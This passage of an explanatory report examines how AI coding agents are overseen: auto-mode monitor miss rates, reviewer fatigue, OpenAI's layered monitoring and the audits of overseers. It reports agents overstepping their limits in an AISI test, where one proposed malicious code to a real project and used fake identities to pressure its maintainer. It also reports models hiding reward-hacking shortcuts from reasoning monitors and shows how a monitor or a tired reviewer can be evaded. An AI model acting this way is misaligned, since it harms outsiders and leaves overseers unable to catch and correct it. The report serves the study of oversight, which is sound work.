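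| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions used | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions beyond what a vague request allowed | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research with Anthropic | Artificial attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

These figures are consistent, because the monitor has the least information to judge by when a request is vague. Part of the 81% also comes from the design, which lets file edits inside the project skip the monitor. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions in that test that changed something. When agents lacked the right command, they often got the same effect by editing a file.

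The Apollo result shows that testing can improve a monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of successful attacks and later tried others that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The 7% figure covers both sets of attacks, including those Anthropic had been able to prepare for.

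*Shall We Approve?*, an October experiment by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), includes an example of what the monitor misses by reading only commands. A user asks an agent to delete old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the same command in two projects. In one, the project's own script deletes only the old files, but in the other it also deletes the source code. Anthropic designed its monitor to examine scripts the agent has just written, but the command does not show what a script already in the project does.

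Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks whose harm was hidden in such tools. With auto mode, harm still occurred in 62.7% of them, compared with 71.6% when the agent needed no approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the monitor and another company's model as the agent, so they did not test auto mode exactly as Anthropic sells it.

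Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project. An AI reviewer then sees what changed and decides whether to keep the result. When the researchers replaced the usual monitor in Claude Code with Caper, harm fell to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and 10.0% on the broader set.

Being stricter would not have achieved this, because each hidden-harm task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. A reviewer that saw the conversation but not the effects blocked 61.8% of the twins, while Caper blocked 1.0%. The researchers both invented Caper and built the hidden-harm set, so another group should repeat the test. Caper works only for effects that stay inside the copy. It could undo a deleted file but not a sent email, so the researchers cut off the network while a command ran.

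Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable if such reviews are rare and the person has time to find out what a command will do. A user who only glances at the actions, as the testers did, would catch very little.

### Sending more to a tiring reviewer

Auto mode blocks most dangerous actions itself. In another common design, software approves the actions that look safe and sends the rest to a person. Sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending fewer, because the reviewer may get tired.

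Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult. Software gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%:

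r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of reviews so far.

In a smaller example, an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer can review 25. The software is fairly good at picking out the riskiest actions, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among those it escalates.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions the software allows | Dangerous actions the reviewer misses | Total let through |
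|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Turan's results also show that escalating every action can be less safe than escalating only some. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy escalated 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 57%. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy escalated 72% of actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 39%.

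An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the policy escalates 88% of routine actions, adding 50 routine actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If the policy escalates only 26%, the reviewer doesn't tire until the attacker has added about 100.

This is a model, not a study of people, and Turan says the result follows from the assumption about fatigue. One person labelled all 125 actions, and "risky" is partly a matter of opinion. When an AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes, their labels agreed only moderately.

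The August study suggests that a fresh reviewer catches less than the 100% assumed in the model. Suppose the reviewer instead catches 17% of dangerous actions at first, falling steadily to 5% after 50 reviews. In the smaller example, about 9.0 of the ten dangerous actions would then get through if the software escalated 40 actions, and 9.2 if it escalated all 100. Escalating fewer actions would still be slightly better, but it would make little difference because the reviewer misses so much from the start. An organisation should therefore measure how much its reviewers catch when fresh before trying to optimise the number of escalations.

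### Designing AI agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different lesson from approval fatigue. They argue that current AI agents make people worse at overseeing them, partly by eroding human skills, and that developers should give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

The case for automatic checks starts with the demands on the programmer, who wants to finish a piece of work but also has to approve the agent's steps, follow its plan, check its accuracy and foresee what might go wrong. The relevant information is long, technical and scattered, and it arrives faster than anyone can read it. Under this load, people fall back on quick, habitual judgements and find it hard to switch to careful thinking in the middle of a task.

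Training could make this worse, because developers often use people's reactions to improve their models, and a tired user may approve anything that sounds confident. If developers count these approvals as success, they may train agents to write smooth summaries and simple plans that discourage scrutiny. An agent might also learn which failures users tend to notice and conceal the others.

This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but the figures from Claude Code show why approval would be a poor training signal. If users approve 97% of all requests and, like the testers, 86% of dangerous ones, an approval is almost no evidence that a request is safe. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, the rate among approved requests is still about 0.9 in 1,000.

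Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds, which might look like this for a coding agent:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user writes down what a database change should do before seeing the agent's version |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a meaningful part of the work and presents all its changes together |
| Monitoring of oversight | The company plants errors and checks whether review times fall while approvals stay the same |
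| Training and practice | Programmers regularly write code without the agent |
| Workload limits | Reviewers take breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks |
| Suitable roles | The reviewer has the right expertise and does not benefit from a quick approval |

They want developers and employers to combine several of these measures. Employers control shifts and developers control the design of the approval screen, so neither can change both alone.

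They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation or may trust it too much. The third is that well-trained AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They consider this unproven and note that training on human preferences can reward agents for pleasing people whose judgement has already declined.

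The replies are stronger as a diagnosis than as support for the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike friction, and Claude Code's users already take steps to avoid it. If a developer adds more, more users might turn the checks off unless their employers prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues also recognise that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work to improve the measure instead of the review. For example, a programmer whose manager tracks review times can leave the review window open without reading the code.

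The August study raises the objection that a monitor may catch far more than a person does, which none of the three objections quite covers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks only for properties that need no judgement, and as a supplement to human review. Auto mode goes much further, because it uses a monitor to automate judgements about what the user meant.

They could fairly reply that people still have to write the blocking rules, investigate misses and take over when the monitor keeps blocking an agent. Auto mode gives users less practice at taking over. A user whom Claude Code calls back after three hours and 20 blocked actions has probably not followed the work. Working regularly without the agent would help users keep the skill they need, and a short record of the blocked actions would help them catch up.

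A company could test how much the remedies add by planting the same dangerous commands in three groups of sessions. In the first group, reviewers would approve or reject each command as usual. In the second, they would first write down what each important command should change. In the third, they would see only a few commands a day, chosen by the monitor, along with a report of their effects. If reviewers in the second or third group caught many commands that the monitor had missed, human review would be worth keeping in that form.

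## How AI laboratories and outside assessors watch AI agents

When the automatic monitor in Claude Code blocks too many actions, the agent can ask its user. AI laboratories and the organisations that test their models also run agents for hours with no user to ask. They often switch off safety filters to see the most a model can do. In July 2026, agents in one such test began acting against people who had no part in it.

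### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced AI models, often before their release. In one test, it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it did 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

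In ten of the runs, an agent took actions outside its task that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but that figure doesn't reliably predict how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some task instructions also contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible by permitted means. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents also broke rules when the instructions were correct.

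In the most serious run, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It then created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

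The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

### Which layers failed and which held

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| The models' training | Did not keep agents within the task in ten runs |
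| Task instructions | Did not forbid deceiving outsiders or misusing the internet |
| Developers' filters | AISI had switched them off |
| Limits on internet access | AISI had left access open |
| Live monitoring of the test | AISI had not built any |
| General security monitoring | Raised the alarm, up to three days after the first action |
| Isolation from AISI's own systems | Held, but no agent tried to break out |
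| The maintainer | Refused the code |

AISI had deliberately removed two of these layers and never built a third. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Citigroup made a similar mistake when it loosened a trading limit in 2020 and left it unreviewed for two years. Both decisions were sensible when made but became bad ones because no one was required to review them.

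The agents never tested the isolation of AISI's own systems, so it deserves less credit than it seems to. AISI's response to the alarm deserves more credit, because staff acted fast once they knew about the problem, whereas staff at Knight Capital saw their problem and could not work out what to do. But AISI was slow to notice what the agents were doing, and a monitor that watched the runs live might have flagged or blocked those actions days earlier.

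### A maintainer who had not agreed to the job

The maintainer could read the code and refuse it, and so had the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues look for in an overseer. But the maintainer was not part of AISI's oversight. AISI had not told them about the test, could not limit their workload and did not know how often they let bad code through.

The maintainer refused the agent's code, whereas the people who tested Claude Code approved 86% of dangerous commands. A likely reason is that maintainers receive code from strangers and lose little by turning it down, while a programmer who rejects a command from their own agent delays their own work. Nobody has compared the two groups directly, and one refusal is weak evidence about the next. Even if maintainers in general refused 95% of malicious proposals, an agent that tried 20 projects would have a 64% chance of getting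 its code into at least one.

AISI similarly concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. That vigilance came from people who had never heard of the test and who spent their time dealing with a risk AISI had chosen to take.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. It was also resuming most of the paused tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

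UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets out the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This seems right. A block on network access, like a trading limit, doesn't depend on anyone judging what an agent is trying to do. But it also makes the test a less realistic measure of what an attacker could do with the model.

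### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

Laboratories can't cut their agents off so completely, because staff use the agents for real work. The laboratories rely more on monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring has changed a lot within a year.

In March 2026, OpenAI checked its internal coding agents after each session ended. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that an AI model read the agents' actions and written reasoning, looked for conflicts with the user's intentions or the company's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. Reviewing sessions afterwards can reveal a problem but not stop it, and for a run as long as the one at AISI, the first review would have come after 34 hours.

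OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for very long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests before internal release had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, wrote new tests, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Monitoring whole runs can catch an agent that copies customer records at one step and shares them much later, even when each step looks ordinary by itself.

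The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, has four automatic layers:

| Layer | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which read the numbers a model computes internally as it works |
| 1 | An AI model acting as a reviewer |
| 2 | An AI agent acting as an investigator |
| 3 | A further automated investigation |

Besides agents in internal use, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring layers check for unauthorised actions and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. People decide how to respond to the cases the layers escalate, so software largely selects which cases they see. The stated aim is for people to be able to intervene before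 an incident grows.

If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, the misses add up. Suppose the probes flag 90% of harmful runs, the later automatic layers pass on 90% of those, and people recognise 80% of what reaches them. The whole system then catches about 65% of harmful runs. Its miss rate of about 35% is higher than any single layer's. Two people watching the same plant can each catch what the other misses, but in this chain nobody can recover a case that an earlier layer dropped. OpenAI may still need such a chain, because people could not read everything its agents do.

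*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside test published by the non-profit evaluator METR, found gaps in the coverage of the monitoring system that OpenAI used in July.

The company also tests the system itself, with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of its internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats monitoring during training and internal use as one of three ways to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Because monitoring is also used for measurement, a monitor that misses bad behaviour both fails to stop it and makes the model look better than it is.

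### When written reasoning becomes poor evidence

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This is useful as long as the reasoning reflects what the model does, but training can weaken that link by accident.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which it penalised a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the training was working.

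Those percentages are the minimum miss rates for a monitor that reads only the reasoning. Out of 1,000 shortcuts, even a perfect reader would have missed 112 before the change and 364 after it. The monitor would have raised fewer alarms even though it read just as well, and the drop would have looked like an improvement in the agent's behavior.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar separation for groups of AI agents, in which developers keep both the agents' messages to one another and the scores from safety monitors out of any training signal. This rule is hard to follow because, when a monitor finds bad behaviour, the obvious remedy is to train the model until the monitor stops finding it. That training could teach the model to hide the behaviour, so the developer has to fix the tasks that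 rewarded it instead.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor even when it is complete. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

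Anthropic then ran its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards caught two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real consequences.

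Three incidents are too few to rank the monitors, and Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it tested the monitors. But the company's staff had made the same mistake as the monitor. In July, they wrote that the models appeared to attack real targets because the models believed the targets were part of the exercise. The staff later concluded that they should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its own statements.

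Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this more directly for AISI. They took the summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator producing the results of its actions, or asked it questions about the situation.

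As the researchers added statements, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 statements included, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often poor. For instance, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was also an AI system, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all in favour of the maintainer being simulated. An honest reasoner would presumably make some mistakes in the other direction.

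Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in a test, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain outside one.

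Asking an AI agent whether an action would be harmful is therefore a poor way to predict whether the agent will take it. An agent's statement that the situation is a simulation also excuses little, because OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. Still, ignoring an agent's reasoning altogether would be an overreaction, since Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it. A reasonable compromise is to treat a model's reasoning as grounds for raising an alarm, but never for cancelling one raised by its actions. Auto mode goes further by hiding the agent's explanations from the monitor.

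### Assessors inside the laboratories

Almost everything known about these systems comes from the organisations that run them. AISI could provide an outside view of the laboratories, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both invited assessors to work inside the company. The terms appear in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026):

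| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The assessors publish independently |
| The laboratory's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

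Anthropic gives one assessor broader access, while OpenAI uses more assessors. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Several assessors using different methods are more likely to notice different things, but each may see too little to understand how the parts fit together. Citigroup had this problem after testing its trading systems one at a time.

Companies have a legitimate reason to redact assessors' reports. If an assessor finds a way round a monitor, publishing the details before the company has fixed it would help an attacker, or perhaps an AI agent that later reads them. But a company could also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing findings. For example, if an assessor found that a monitor covers only 70% of training runs, the company could reasonably withhold which runs are uncovered but would have little justification for withholding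 the 70% figure.

Delaying a report can do as much damage as redacting it, because a finding about a model may be of little use to the public six months later, when the company has replaced the model. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the damage depends largely on how often its assessors agree to one. Assessors could state in each report how long the company asked them to wait and how many passages it removed.

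The test of OpenAI's monitoring shows how much private and public findings can differ. From 21 July to 11 August, the two testers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public account is separate and more general. The company needs the details most, but outsiders have to trust the testers' summary of how serious the gaps were.

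Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's position in one important respect, because banks must accept examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's incidents also rests on a contract. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to allow METR as much time as it needs. METR has wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

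METR also takes part in nearly all of these arrangements. It works inside both companies, is investigating Anthropic's incidents and has agreed to review AISI's, which gives it an unusually good basis for comparison. But if METR's staff share a blind spot, it will affect most of the outside scrutiny. AISI's incident, however, had two sets of investigators. A few researchers at AISI and at Anthropic could read the full transcripts, a larger group could read versions without sensitive details, and the two organisations published separate analyses on the same day.

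### The European Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models without an invitation, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. At that point, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

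The Commission's powers may not cover the incidents that prompted its interest. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission can inspect a model that a company sells but not the experiments the company runs on it before selling it. The known incidents at Anthropic happened in such experiments.

Investigations may also discourage openness. The Commission learned of the hacks because the companies disclosed them, and in September OpenAI had gone further by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A company that expects each such report to attract an investigator may publish fewer of them, unless it expects worse consequences for keeping quiet.

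### Testing the overseers

Assessors and regulators cannot watch a laboratory's monitoring every day, so the laboratory has to find the gaps in that monitoring itself. Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how difficult this is.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had mistakenly left out a set of transcripts, and discovered this in August only because it was collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. At two minutes per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 307,000 hours, or a year's work for about 170 people at 1,800 hours each.

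The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find than the unknown ones, since somebody had already found them. Anthropic would need many more cases with known answers to measure the miss rate properly.

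Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with planted errors: constructed failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. The organisation knows the right answer to a constructed failure because it wrote the case. For a real past case, it first has to establish the answer by giving reviewers enough time and resources, then compare that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

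Suppose a laboratory gives two experienced people a week to examine a batch of old alerts, and they find 40 that needed action. The staff on duty had acted on 28 and missed 12, a miss rate of 30%. If most of the missed alerts came near the end of long shifts, the laboratory should reduce the workload. If most involved software that nobody on duty understood, it should train people or bring in a specialist. A record of each missed alert and the reason for it is therefore more useful than the percentage alone.

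Where the laboratory plants the errors also matters. A false alert shown directly to the duty staff tests only them. If the laboratory instead introduces a harmful run at the start of the chain, it tests every layer and learns whether the case would have reached a person at all. It would have to simulate the run so that the test does no damage.

Workload needs a limit that somebody enforces. Reid and colleagues would set one for each reviewer, level of risk and period, and track several signs of strain:

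| Measure | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Age of the oldest waiting case | Reviewers cannot keep up |
| Approvals per hour and time per case | Reviewers are rushing |
| Share of cases escalated or overridden | Reviewers have become less critical, or the cases have changed |
| Share of planted errors caught | Reviewers are missing more real errors too |

The other measures can't be interpreted without the planted errors. An empty queue, for example, may mean that staff are efficient or that they approve everything. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be overloaded long before any visible failure, so waiting for an incident is a bad way to find its limit.

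They also propose a test of understanding, in which reviewers use the records of completed work to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation measures their accuracy, speed and confidence, and which exchanges between agents they missed. Knight Capital's staff would have found this exercise useful. It takes much longer than counting planted errors, so an organisation could probably run it only on a sample of work.

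Published results are scarce. Reid and colleagues recommend these tests but do not report how reviewers perform in them. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's August study, in which hired testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the testers did not know the code and did not do this work professionally. Anthropic has also published how its monitors performed on the company's own incidents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many planted cases its duty staff catch.

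Records of missed cases are just as hard to obtain. Reid and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents mostly list harms that were already public, while companies keep quiet about the failures they contain, partly to protect their reputations. Those contained failures would be the most useful to other organisations because they show which layers missed the problem and which one stopped it.

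The embedded assessors are well placed to fill part of this gap. They could plant 100 cases over a few months, without telling the duty staff which cases were planted, and publish the share that the staff caught. A single percentage would be of little use to an attacker, so the laboratory would have no good reason to redact it.
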